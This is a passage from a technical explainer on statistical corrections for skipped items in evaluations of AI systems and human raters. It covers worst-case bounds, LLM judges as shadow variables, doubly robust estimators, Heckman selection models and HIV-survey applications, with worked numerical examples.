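where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The solution is 1.96 when the width is zero and falls to about 1.645 once the width exceeds two standard errors. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relies on a hidden condition, that the estimate of the width becomes extremely precise as the width approaches zero. Simple skipping meets this condition, because the estimated share of skips varies less and less between samples as skips become rare.

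The interval shows how much a larger test can help:

| Questions in the test | Estimated bounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56.6% to 86.6% | 54.0% to 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 56.6% to 86.6% | 55.8% to 87.2% |
| 100,000 | 56.6% to 86.6% | 56.3% to 86.8% |

With 1,000 questions, the interval is about 34 points wide, and 30 of those points come from skipping. Evaluators should report the bounds next to the interval. Otherwise, a reader may think that adding questions would make the interval much narrower.

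The same method works after adding assumptions, but the new limits need new standard errors. For example, the range of 64.1% to 80.9% becomes an interval of 61.9% to 83.3%.

### Using a language model to narrow the bounds

A language model can often assess the items that people skip. In February 2026, researchers proposed using such assessments, even inaccurate ones, to narrow the bounds. They call an assessment used this way a "weak shadow variable".

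The method assumes that among items with the same true outcome and the same recorded features, the assessment is unrelated to whether a person skipped the item. If *m* is the model's assessment, *s* the true outcome and *x* the recorded features, then

P(m | s, x, answered) = P(m | s, x, skipped)

For example, suppose an AI judge reads all 1,000 chatbot replies from the rater example. Among the 700 that the rater judged, it flags 60 of the 75 unacceptable replies (80%) and 125 of the 625 acceptable ones (20%). It also flags 105 of the 300 skipped replies, or 35%. Under the assumption, its error rates are the same for skipped replies. If *u* is the share of skipped replies that are unacceptable, then

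0.8u + 0.2(1 − u) = 0.35

This gives *u* = 25%, or 75 unacceptable replies among those skipped. The failure rate for all 1,000 replies is then 15.0%, which is the true rate in that example. The range of 7.5% to 37.5% has shrunk to a single value, even though the AI judge is wrong roughly a fifth of the time.

When ratings have more than two levels, the data are usually consistent with a range of averages, because a yes-or-no assessment can't separate all the levels. In that case, the method searches every combination of skip rates (one per true rating) that fits the data and reports the lowest and highest averages.

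The researchers tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which people had already rated from 1 to 5. They simulated missing ratings by having language models play customers and decide whether to leave a rating. They used other prompts to produce the assessments. On average, the method gave a range 0.23 rating points wide, about 89% narrower than the 2.05-point range without the assessments. The middle of the range was off by 0.06 points on average.

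The narrowest ranges came from prompts that asked for a neutral auditor's view or a yes-or-no judgement of whether the customer's problem was solved. Prompts that described the customer's personality could predict ratings better, but they also reflected traits that affect whether a customer leaves a rating, which violates the assumption. The violations were small in the simulation, but real people may skip for reasons that the simulated customers didn't have. The 89% figure may therefore not carry over to a real labelling job.

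The assumption matters because, without outside information about a language model's errors, its labels are consistent with any true share from 0% to 100%, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows. Asking several models doesn't solve this, because they may all make the same mistakes. In the example, the 700 human judgements supply the error rates, and the assumption lets us apply them to the skipped replies.

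Chen and colleagues also give bounds that assume only minimum levels of accuracy for the AI judge. If the judge flags at least 70% of the unacceptable replies among those skipped and clears at least 70% of the acceptable ones, the overall failure rate is between 9.6% and 22.5%. This range is about 13 points wide, compared with 30 for the worst-case bounds.

The shadow-variable method suits human raters better than AI systems that skip questions. When a human rater skips a chatbot reply, a judge can still assess the reply's quality. When an AI system skips a question, there is no answer to assess. A judge can only estimate how hard the question looks, and the system may have skipped it because it looked hard.

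In the invented test, the assumption fails if an evaluator uses the easy and hard labels as the shadow variable. Among the questions the system answered, 86% of those it got right and 40% of those it got wrong were easy. If the assumption held, between 40% and 86% of the skipped questions would be easy. Only 20% are, so no value of *K* fits the data and the evaluator can reject the assumption. A less extreme violation could go unnoticed and produce a narrow range that excludes the true score.

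## Correcting the score with known features of the items

An evaluator who needs a single score instead of a range can often estimate it from known features of the items. If the skipped answers are missing at random given the recorded features, the answered items of each kind show how the system would have done on the skipped ones. The evaluator can use this information by weighting, by prediction, or by combining the two. Choe and colleagues trace weighting to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, and the combined method to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994.

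### Weighting and prediction

The invented test has one recorded feature, difficulty. The system answered 90% of the 600 easy questions and 40% of the 400 hard ones. Weighting makes each answered question also represent skipped questions of the same difficulty. An answered hard question counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 questions, and an answered easy one as 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

For each item, let *a* be 1 if the system answered it and 0 if not, let *s* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let *e(x)* be the chance that the system answers an item with features *x*. With *n* items in the test, the weighted estimate is

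F = (1/n) × Σ a × s / e(x)

where Σ means adding up over all items. The 486 right answers to easy questions count as 540, and the 80 right answers to hard questions count as 200. The estimate is 740 / 1,000, or 74.0%.

Prediction uses the answered items to estimate *m(x)*, the chance that an answer is right for an item with features *x*, and averages it over the whole test:

F = (1/n) × Σ m(x)

The system was right on 90% of the easy questions it answered and 50% of the hard ones, so this gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, which is again 74.0%.

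The correction removes about half of the error. Accuracy on answered items was 12.9 points too high, while the corrected score of 74.0% is 6 points above the true 68.0%. The rest remains because the system would have done 20 points worse on skipped questions than on answered ones with the same label, so the correction overestimates its number of right answers by 60.

If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval around 74.0% runs from about 70.3% to 77.7%, which excludes the true score. A larger test would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

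The same method gives the true failure rate for the rater who judged 700 of 1,000 chatbot replies, because the skipped replies were no worse than judged ones of the same difficulty. The rater found 5% of the easy replies and 30% of the hard ones unacceptable, so the corrected rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15.0%.

### The doubly robust estimate

Real items have many features, such as subject, length and wording, and an evaluator can't put every combination in its own group. They need one statistical model to estimate *e(x)* and another to estimate *m(x)*, and either model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimate uses both:

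F = (1/n) × Σ [ m(x) + (a / e(x)) × (s − m(x)) ]

One way to correct the score starts with a prediction for every item. It then measures how far off the predictions were on the answered items, and weights those errors to represent the skipped items too.

Suppose an evaluator forgets to include difficulty in one or both models. Without it, the chance model gives every question a 70% chance of an answer, and the prediction model gives every question an 80.9% chance of being right.

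| Models that include difficulty | Weighting | Prediction | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Prediction model only | 80.9% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Chance model only | 74.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| Neither | 80.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |

The doubly robust estimate requires only one of the models to be right. It still gives 74.0%, because it protects against mistakes in modeling the recorded features but can't correct for a feature that nobody recorded.

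If *ê* and *m̂* are the two models' estimates, the error is the average of

(e − ê)(m − m̂) / ê

The error is zero if either model is perfect and small if both are slightly off. For example, a 10% error in the chance and a 10-point error in the prediction produce an error of at most about one point. The error can be large when both models are bad. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 scores with a true average of 5. The doubly robust estimate was typically off by about 0.15 when at least one model was right and by about 1.5 when both were wrong.

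### Tests on classifiers that abstain

Choe and colleagues treat a classifier's abstentions as missing predictions, so they can use these methods to compare classifiers. They tested this on the simulation from the first section, where the two classifiers differed by about 0.12 in full-answer accuracy but by less than half as much on the items they answered.

The inputs were points in a square, and each classifier drew a boundary between two classes. Each classifier skipped 80% of the points near its boundary and 20% of the rest. Choe and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with 2,000 points each, and counted how often a 95% interval for the difference in full-answer accuracy missed the true value. A sound interval should miss 5% of the time. The table shows each miss rate, with the average width of the interval in brackets.

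| Models used for the estimates | Prediction | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% (0.00) | 76% (0.09) | 100% (0.04) |
| Random forest | 64% (0.02) | 14% (0.13) | 5% (0.07) |
| Super learner | 91% (0.01) | 3% (0.12) | 5% (0.06) |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and the super learner combines random forests with two other flexible methods. With either method, the doubly robust interval missed the true value at the intended rate, and with the super learner it was also half as wide as the weighting interval. Prediction alone gave very narrow intervals that usually missed the true value.

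The regressions failed because skips were common in a band across the middle of the square and rare on both sides of it, a pattern that a straight-line model can't represent. With both models wrong, the doubly robust interval missed every time. An evaluator should therefore use flexible models and cross-fit them, which means fitting them on one part of the data, applying them to another, and rotating the parts until every item has been held out. Cross-fitting prevents a model from looking accurate on items it has memorized.

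Choe and colleagues also compared image classifiers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They scored the probabilities each classifier gave the classes, with higher scores being better. They had the hidden predictions, so they could check the results.

| Comparison | Difference with no skipping | 95% doubly robust interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier with a strict and a loose confidence cutoff | 0.000 | −0.005 to 0.018 |
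| Same classifier with two random skipping rules | 0.000 | −0.014 to 0.008 |
| Two different classifiers with the same random skipping rule | −0.029 | −0.051 to −0.028 |

All three intervals contain the right value, though the last only barely does. In the first comparison, the strict cutoff raised the score on answered images by 0.06 and lowered coverage by 20 points. The method correctly found no difference between the underlying classifiers.

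That success was partly luck. A classifier with a fixed cutoff skips every image below it, so positivity fails. Choe and colleagues explain that the two versions skipped many of the same images and had similar scores on those they skipped (0.604 and 0.576), so the errors largely cancelled out. This would not have happened in an estimate of either version's own score.

### When skips depend on more than the recorded features

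The method's other condition is that the scores of skipped items are missing at random. Choe and colleagues' proof that this condition holds, described in the first section, requires test items that the classifier didn't see in training. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system can meet that requirement by testing the system on its own patients' records.

Fresh test items aren't enough for a language model that samples its reasoning, because the same reasoning can determine both whether the model answers and what answer it gives. Suppose a model gets one question 100 times. In 60 runs the reasoning goes smoothly, and the model answers and is right 54 times. In the other 40 it gets stuck and skips, and it would have been right only 12 times if it had answered. Its accuracy is 90% when it answers, but its full-answer accuracy is 66%. Adjusting for the complete text of the question wouldn't help,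 because the text was the same in all 100 runs.

Turning off random sampling solves this problem by making the reasoning nearly identical each time. But the model then almost always answers a given question or almost always skips it, so positivity fails for that question.

The few features evaluators usually adjust for may also explain only a small part of the skipping. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 four-option factual questions. They measured each model's confidence without a skip option, then repeated the questions with one. Confidence affected skipping roughly ten times as much as the other factors they tested, including the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, and how well retrieved sources matched it.

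They also changed the confidence signal inside one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model skipped less when they strengthened the signal and more when they weakened it, so confidence was a cause of the skipping. Because confidence also helps predict whether an answer is right, adjusting only for difficulty and topic is likely to leave much of the bias in place, as it does in the invented test.

If the evaluator measures confidence as Kumaran and colleagues did, by running the test without a skip option, that run also produces the missing answers. The evaluator can then score those answers directly instead of adding confidence to the adjustment. Correcting for selection on factors that the evaluator can't measure requires a different kind of model, such as Heckman's.

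### Testing for positivity

A practical test of positivity starts with a table that lists the number of answers for each kind of item used in the adjustment and the weight given to each answer.

Suppose the invented system had answered only 8 of the 400 hard questions. Each of those answers would count as 50 questions, and 40% of the estimated score would rest on 8 answers. One more right answer among them would raise the estimate by five points. A useful summary is the effective number of answers:

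(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the original test, the 700 answers give a score as precise as 600 equally weighted answers would. If only 8 hard questions were answered, the 548 answers would give a score only as precise as about 48 equally weighted ones.

When there are too many features for a table, the evaluator can check the lowest estimated chances of an answer instead. In a simulation by Choe and colleagues, flexible doubly robust intervals kept the right error rate when every input had at least a 20% chance of an answer, but missed the true value too often when the minimum was lower. The 20% limit is specific to that simulation. Evaluators often cap the weights when some chances are very small, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

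A statistical model can also estimate a 10% chance of an answer for a kind of item that the system never answers. To check for this, the evaluator can take a random sample of skipped items and submit each one, say, 20 times with the original prompt and settings. An item with a 10% chance of an answer has an 88% chance of getting at least one in 20 tries, so if a large share of these items get none, that suggests the model's estimates are too high.

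Safety refusals are especially likely to fail this check. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated prompts five times at each of several temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Depending on the model, only 5% to 12% of prompts got both a refusal and an answer at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1. The models consistently refused most of the prompts. Some of the apparent changes between refusing and answering were errors by the AI judge that classified the replies, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature 0.

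Skips due to uncertainty may vary more from run to run. When Ling and colleagues repeated skipped logic questions three times, the models answered about a third of them at least once. But an evaluator shouldn't simply fill the gaps with those answers, because they may come from runs in which the reasoning happened to go well.

The correction can still work if a system always skips certain questions, as long as it answers others of the same kind and would do equally well on the skipped ones. If it never answers any questions of one kind, the evaluator can correct the score for the other kinds and set bounds on the score for that kind. If the invented system had refused all 400 hard questions and been right on 90% of the easy ones it answered, its full-answer accuracy would be between 54% and 94%, assuming the skipped easy questions were no harder than the answered ones. Choe and colleagues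 would prefer evaluators to require a little randomness in the skipping, so that the system answers some questions of every kind.

### Missing ratings within conversations

The same estimators can correct for missing human ratings, but ratings often come in groups. Zeng and colleagues studied this with OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset of chatbot-style messages that people wrote and rated. Their cleaned version has 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversations, with ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity.

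The study hid some of the ratings using a rule based on each message's content and whether it came from the user or the assistant, so that each estimate could be compared with the true average. Averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and the intervals around them did not contain the true average. The doubly robust estimates were closer to it.

Messages in the same conversation share a topic and reply to one another, so their ratings tend to be similar. A tenth message from a long joke adds less information about humour in general than a message from a new conversation would. If every message in a conversation got the same rating, the dataset would contain only 9,808 independent ratings, one per conversation. If the conversations were also equally long, the true standard error would be almost three times the one computed by treating all 81,937 messages as independent.

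The remedy is to add up the messages' contributions to the estimate within each conversation, then calculate the standard error from how much these totals vary between conversations. This made a difference for humour, where the true average fell outside the interval calculated as if messages were independent but inside the one that accounted for conversations. The same remedy applies to a benchmark with ten questions about each document, or to ratings of many replies by the same person.

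Whether someone rates a message can also depend on what came before it. For example, a user who has had three poor replies may stop giving feedback. Zeng and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the chance of a rating being missing depended on the conversation so far, and gave both models a summary of that history as a feature. The corrected estimates were closer to the truth for quality, humour and toxicity, but not for creativity. Allowing for conversations widened the intervals by at least 10%.

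These results come from favourable conditions, since the rule that hid the ratings used only features that the correction could also use. Real raters may skip a message because they are tired or don't understand the joke, and these reasons can't be fully inferred from the message's text.

### Adding ratings from an AI judge

An AI judge can rate every item, including those that people skip, so its ratings are a natural feature for the prediction model. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a doubly robust estimate of this kind for evaluations in which people review only some of the items. If the evaluator chose those items at random with known probabilities, and the reviewers completed all their reviews, the estimate is right on average even if the AI judge is poor.

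When people choose what to skip, an AI judge's ratings may not be enough to correct the score. In the rater example from the previous section, the AI judge flagged 185 of the replies that the rater judged, and 60 of these were unacceptable. It didn't flag the other 515, of which 15 were unacceptable. The AI judge also flagged 105 of the skipped replies. Applying the same rates to the skipped replies predicts about 40 unacceptable ones and an overall failure rate of 11.5%, but the true rate is 15.0%. The estimate is too low because skipped replies were mostly on hard topics, so they were more often unacceptable than judged replies with the same flag. The shadow-variable method got 15.0% from the same flags because it instead assumes that the AI judge's error rates are the same for judged and skipped replies.

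*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) tested several estimates on two sets of chatbot conversations. PRISM has helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100, and DICES has harm ratings from 1 to 4. The AI ratings came from "personas", in which a language model rates as if it were a person with a given age, background and other traits. The table shows the average error in the estimated mean rating and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true mean.

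| Method | PRISM: error | PRISM: intervals with the true mean | DICES: error | DICES: intervals with the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Prediction with AI ratings | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, chances estimated first | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

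Weighting alone was worse than no correction on both datasets. The chance that someone will rate a text is hard to estimate from the text, and dividing by a small, badly estimated chance can produce a huge weight. The best method avoids the division by training a model to produce the weights directly.

The test was harder than correcting for skips alone, because the conversations and raters also differed from those the estimate was meant to represent. It was also partly artificial, because GPT-5 generated the PRISM ratings that stood in for human ones, and the researchers simulated which ratings were missing. But they chose realistic rates of missing ratings. In the original studies, 6.9% of PRISM participants gave no ratings after the background survey, and 15.4% of DICES raters were excluded for failing attention checks.

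### Filling in missing labels many times

Sometimes the system has answered every item but the evaluator lacks some of the correct labels. A bank may learn only months later which of the payments its system flagged were fraudulent. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, handle this with multiple imputation, which means filling in the missing labels many times and seeing how much the score changes:

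1. Estimate the probability that each missing label is positive (for example, that a payment is fraudulent).
2. Draw a label for each of these items at random, using its probability.
3. Compute the score as if the labels were complete.
4. Repeat many times and report the spread of the scores.

This is convenient for measures that aren't simple averages, such as precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of fraudulent payments that the system flags). Dervovic and Cashmore also give a formula that approximates the spread without the repeated draws.

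They tested the method on six datasets with up to 30% of the labels missing. When 30% were missing completely at random, the average error in estimated accuracy was 0.8 points with the method and 1.2 points when the unlabelled items were left out. These gains depended on calibrated probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the items given a 70% probability are positive. Giving every missing label a 50% probability instead raised the error to 7.5 points.

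Dervovic and Cashmore then removed positive and negative labels at different rates, so that the labels were missing not at random. For most measures, multiple imputation still did better than leaving items out, but not for recall. When few of the missing labels were positive, the probabilities implied too many positives among them. The method therefore overcounted the fraud that the system had missed, and its estimate of recall was too low.

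The probabilities need to be calibrated for the items with missing labels, and good calibration on the labelled items doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the evaluator uses the same method to fill in skipped answers in the invented test, drawing a result for each one from the 90% and 50% accuracy rates on the answered questions. Then 95% of the scores fall between about 72.4% and 75.6%. More draws wouldn't bring the range closer to 68.0%, because the method assumes that the system would have done as well on the questions it skipped as on the ones it answered.

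## Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see: the Heckman model

Adjusting for difficulty still left the invented test's score 6 points too high, because something besides the difficulty label affected both which questions the system skipped and which it could answer. James Heckman designed his model for this situation. It has one equation for whether an item is answered and another for its score, and it estimates how strongly unrecorded factors link the two. It replaces the assumption that skipped answers are missing at random with other assumptions that can be just as hard to defend.

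### Two equations with linked errors

Suppose raters score a chatbot's essays from 0 to 100 and skip some of them. The first equation describes whether an essay gets a score:

scored if wγ + u > 0

The second describes the score *y* that the essay gets, or would have got:

y = xβ + ε

Here *x* stands for recorded features that may affect the score, such as topic and length, and *w* contains the same features plus, ideally, something that affects only whether raters skip the essay. The model estimates the weights γ and β. The weighted sum *wγ*, called the index, is high for essays that raters are likely to score.

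The error terms *u* and *ε* cover everything the evaluator didn't record. Heckman's model assumes they follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means each has a bell-shaped curve and a single correlation, ρ, describes how they are related. *u* has a standard deviation of 1, and *ε* has a standard deviation of σ.

If ρ is positive, the unrecorded factors that make raters willing to score an essay tend to go with higher scores. For example, raters may skip a rambling essay because it is tiresome to judge, and the essay may also be poor. If ρ is zero, the missing scores are missing at random given the recorded features, and the methods in the previous section are enough.

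### The inverse Mills ratio

Raters score an essay when *u* is greater than −wγ, so the scored essays have above-average values of *u*. Their average is

λ = φ(wγ) / Φ(wγ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the chance that the essay gets a score. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It is 0.20 for essays with a 90% chance of a score, 0.64 at 60% and 1.75 at 10%. An essay that gets a score against the odds probably had strong unrecorded factors in its favour.

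Each extra unit of *u* comes with an average of ρσ extra points in *ε*. The average score among scored essays with given features is therefore

E(y | scored) = xβ + ρσλ

The first part is what the evaluator wants to know, and the second is the selection bias. An evaluator who can estimate λ for each essay can include it as one more predictor of the score, then leave out its contribution when estimating the average for all essays.

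### Recovering a true average of 60

Suppose the essays' true average is 60, with a standard deviation of 20. Raters score 60% of them, and ρ is 0.5. The bell curve has 60% of its area to the left of 0.253, where its height is 0.386, so λ = 0.386 / 0.6 = 0.644. The scored essays average 60 + 0.5 × 20 × 0.644 = 66.4. The skipped ones would have averaged 50.3.

The evaluator sees only the average score of 66.4 and that raters scored 60% of the essays. These figures fit both a true average of 60 with ρσ = 10 and a true average of 66.4 with no selection bias. To tell these two cases apart, the evaluator needs λ to vary for some reason unrelated to the essays' quality. Suppose a random half of the essays come with a reminder that discourages skipping. Raters score 90% of these, and the reminder doesn't change the score they would give any particular essay.

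| | Share scored | λ | Average of scored essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 60% | 0.644 | 66.44 |
| Reminder | 90% | 0.195 | 61.95 |

Heckman's two-step estimate works as follows:

1. Use all the essays, scored or not, to estimate each one's chance of getting a score, and compute λ from that chance. The usual tool is a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes.
2. Among the scored essays, regress the score on the recorded features and λ.

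This example has no other features, so the second step fits a straight line through two points. Its slope is (66.44 − 61.95) / (0.644 − 0.195) = 10, which is ρσ. The estimated true average is 66.44 − 10 × 0.644 = 60.

The estimate is less precise than an ordinary average. With 1,000 essays, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57 to 63. If the reminder had raised the share scored from 60% to only 65%, the interval would extend about 25 points on either side of the estimate. A variable that barely changes skipping is therefore not very useful, even if it doesn't affect the scores.

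### Right-or-wrong answers

When each answer is either right or wrong, the score equation becomes a second probit model, in which an answer is right if xβ + ε > 0 and *ε* has a standard deviation of 1. This version is called a bivariate probit with selection. It gives three possible outcomes for each item:

- P(answered and right) = Φ₂(wγ, xβ; ρ)
- P(answered and wrong) = Φ₂(wγ, −xβ; −ρ)
- P(skipped) = 1 − Φ(wγ)

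Φ₂(a, b; ρ) is the probability that, of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the first is below *a* and the second is below *b*. Software searches for the values of γ, β and ρ that make the observed results most likely. The estimate of full-answer accuracy is then the average of Φ(xβ) over all items, including the skipped ones.

The invented test shows what can go wrong. Its only recorded feature is difficulty, which affects both skipping and correctness, so it has to be in both equations. The model then fits the data perfectly whatever the value of ρ:

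| Assumed ρ | Estimated full-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Close to −1 | 86.6% |
| 0 | 74.0% |
| One third | 68.0% |
| One half | 64.9% |
| Close to 1 | 56.6% |

The true score is 68.0%, but the results give no reason to choose a ρ of one third over any other value. When ρ is zero, the model gives the same score as weighting, and at the extremes it gives the worst-case bounds. The evaluator still has to make an assumption, now about an unknown correlation instead of the unknown accuracy on skipped questions.

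### Why the model needs an exclusion restriction

The reminder helped because it changed how many essays raters scored but not the scores themselves. The assumption that a variable doesn't affect the scores themselves is called an exclusion restriction, because the evaluator excludes the variable from the score equation. The variable must also affect skipping, which the evaluator can check. The evaluator can't check the exclusion restriction from the answered items alone, because it also concerns the missing scores.

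With detailed scores or many recorded features, software can often produce an estimate without an excluded variable, but the estimate then depends on the assumed bell curves. Because bell curves are symmetrical, the model attributes lopsidedness in the observed scores to skipping. Scores on an easy test are often lopsided even when no items are skipped, because many are close to the maximum, and the model can wrongly treat this as selection bias.

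Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, explain a further problem that arises without an excluded variable. In that case, λ depends on the same features as the score, and over a wide range it is almost a linear function of the index. If the items' indexes are spread evenly over the range that gives a 20% to 80% chance of an answer, the correlation between λ and the index is about −0.997. The regression can then hardly separate the effect of the features from that of selection, and a small change in the data can greatly change the correction.

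In a labelling project, most of the recorded variables don't qualify:

| Variable | Could it be the excluded variable? |
|---|---|
| A randomly assigned reminder or bonus | Yes, if it doesn't also change how carefully people judge |
| The batch an item was in | Yes, if items were shuffled into batches and the instructions stayed the same |
| An item's position in the queue | Perhaps, if the order was random, but tired raters may both skip more and judge worse |
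| Which rater received the item | Sometimes, depending on what the score measures |
| Difficulty, length or topic | No, because these can affect the score directly |
| The rater's confidence or skill | No, because these affect whether the judgement is right |

Item difficulty predicts skipping well, but it also belongs in the score equation because hard items get more wrong answers. Leaving it out of that equation would make the model treat part of its direct effect on scores as selection bias.

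The rater's identity is a less clear-cut case. It plainly fails if the evaluator is measuring how often raters are right, because some raters are better than others. It could work if the evaluator wants to know how many of a chatbot's replies are acceptable and assigns the replies to raters at random, but only if all raters apply the same standard. Otherwise, a lenient rater who skips little would make the replies seem better just by being lenient.

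For an AI system, the wording of the skip instruction could serve as the excluded variable, since Moon found that it can greatly change how often models skip. But wording can also change the answers, so the evaluator would first need to compare accuracy under both wordings on items that the system answers either way. Random assignment is the best way to create a valid excluded variable, but it doesn't prevent the variable from affecting the answers.

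### People who decline HIV tests

The best-known attempts to use the model where refusal itself may be informative come from HIV surveys. People who know or suspect that they have HIV may be less willing to be tested, so results from those who agree could make HIV look rarer than it is.

*Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues, 2011) analysed Zambia's 2007 national health survey, in which 28% of the 7,146 eligible men and 23% of the 7,408 eligible women did not take part in HIV testing. The main excluded variable was the identity of the interviewer. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take a test, but an interviewer can't change the result of a blood test. This is an important difference from labelling, where the person who decides whether to skip also produces the label. A second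 excluded variable was whether the visit took place on the first day of fieldwork in an area, because an early first visit leaves more time to reach people who are out.

Among the men who took the test, 12% had HIV. Filling in the missing results from recorded characteristics also gave 12%, but the selection model gave 21%. The estimated correlation between having HIV and agreeing to a test was −0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.18. The analysis found no such correlation for women.

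Using the correction, *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) estimates that 53% of the men who refused testing had HIV, compared with 12% from filling in their missing results. McGovern and colleagues consider the 53% plausible because studies that follow people over time have found that those who refuse are substantially more likely to have HIV. Those studies are better evidence that the correction should be upward than that it should be this large. The worst-case bounds for all men are roughly 9% and 36%, so the data alone are consistent with anything from a small downward correction to a much larger upward one.

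#### Repeating the analysis

Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, independently repeated the analysis and got 20.1% for men. This rules out a coding mistake but doesn't show that the result is true, because they used the same data and nearly the same assumptions. In other surveys, the correction for men ranged from 0.3 percentage points in Zimbabwe (from 14.8% to 15.1%) to 6.9 in Swaziland (from 19.7% to 26.6%).

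They also found a rough external check in Lesotho. Between surveys in 2004 and 2009, the share of men who took part rose from 71% to 88%, but measured prevalence stayed at about 19%. If many men with HIV had been refusing in 2004, the measured rate should probably have risen as more men took part, unless the true rate fell at the same time. The model's correction for 2004 was small, from 18.9% to 18.6%, but its correction for 2009 was larger, from 18.5% to 20.2%, even though fewer results were missing. Clark and Houle note that the model was hard to fit when so few people had refused.

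The size of the Zambian correction also depends on how the model handles interviewers. The original approach estimated a separate effect for each interviewer, pooling those with few interviews. McGovern and colleagues summarized each interviewer's persuasiveness in a single number and got an estimate of 16.3% for men. They also allowed for uncertainty about ρ, which earlier intervals had left out. Their 95% interval ran from 11.0% to 18.4%, which includes the uncorrected estimate of 12.1% but not the original corrected estimate of 21%.

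In Ghana, where HIV was rare, the standard method put ρ close to 1, which implied that almost none of the men who refused had HIV. An estimate near 1 or −1 is a common warning sign that the data contain too little information to estimate ρ.

#### Changing the assumptions

In *Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies*, a commentary on the 2011 study, Geneletti, Mason and Best (2011) argue that the estimate of ρ isn't really a test of whether data are missing at random, because it depends completely on the choice of excluded variable and the assumed shape of the errors. They would treat any such correction as a sensitivity analysis, reporting how the answer changes under different plausible assumptions.

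Later studies did this. *On the assumption of bivariate normality in selection models* (2015) used the Zambian data to test different forms of dependence between the errors and found similar results each time, about 21% for men, with an interval from 16% to 25%. Its simulations also showed that the model's results can be biased when the errors aren't bivariate normal.

The form of dependence mattered much more in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022), which compared 19 forms using data on 142,706 people in seven African countries. For men in Tanzania, some forms gave a prevalence of about 4% to 5%, and others 6% to 8%. The best-fitting one gave 7.9%, about twice the 3.8% from weighting, and implied that about a third of the men who refused had HIV. Palma and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model was wrong. They also say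 the assumption about interviewers can't be tested and could be wrong if, for instance, survey managers sent their best interviewers to difficult areas.

Geneletti and colleagues had also suggested trying different excluded variables. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, did so in a rural area of South Africa where only 45% of women agreed to be tested. Late in the survey, interviewers offered a food voucher worth 50 rand to the first person they met in each household. Under the best-fitting form of dependence, the estimate for women was 37% when interviewers were the excluded variable, 39% when the voucher was, and 37% when both were. Filling in the missing results instead gave 28%.

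This agreement is better evidence than a second analysis with the same excluded variable would be, because the two variables could be invalid for different reasons. But neither was randomly assigned, and the voucher estimate for women had a wide interval, from 31% to 47%. For men, the estimates were 21% with interviewers and 33% with the voucher, with an interval of 19% to 46% for the voucher estimate.

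#### Bounds without bell curves

An excluded variable can also narrow the worst-case bounds without any assumption about the shape of the errors. If the variable is unrelated to the outcome, the true average is the same in each of its groups, so it must lie within every group's bounds. In the essay example, the bounds are 39.9 to 79.9 without the reminder and 55.8 to 65.8 with it, so the true average for all essays must be between 55.8 and 65.8, apart from sampling error. That range is much less precise than the Heckman estimate of 60, but it doesn't depend on the scores following a bell curve.

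Adegboye, Fujii and colleagues, in *HIV estimation using population-based surveys with non-response*, extend this idea to cases where some candidate variables may be invalid. They compute bounds with each candidate, then take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. This range contains the true average if at least one candidate is valid, again apart from sampling error. For an evaluator with several doubtful candidates, reporting this range is safer than picking one candidate and reporting a single corrected score.

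### Uses in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have mostly used the model to train better predictors from incomplete data. Chawla and Karakoulas tested the bivariate probit on three datasets with biased labels, and it did better than an ordinary probit on all three. Only one dataset, records from a charity's mailing campaign, had naturally occurring selection, and the bivariate probit was the best of all the methods on it. But they measured how well each method ranked people, and a method can rank people well even if its estimate of the average is far off.

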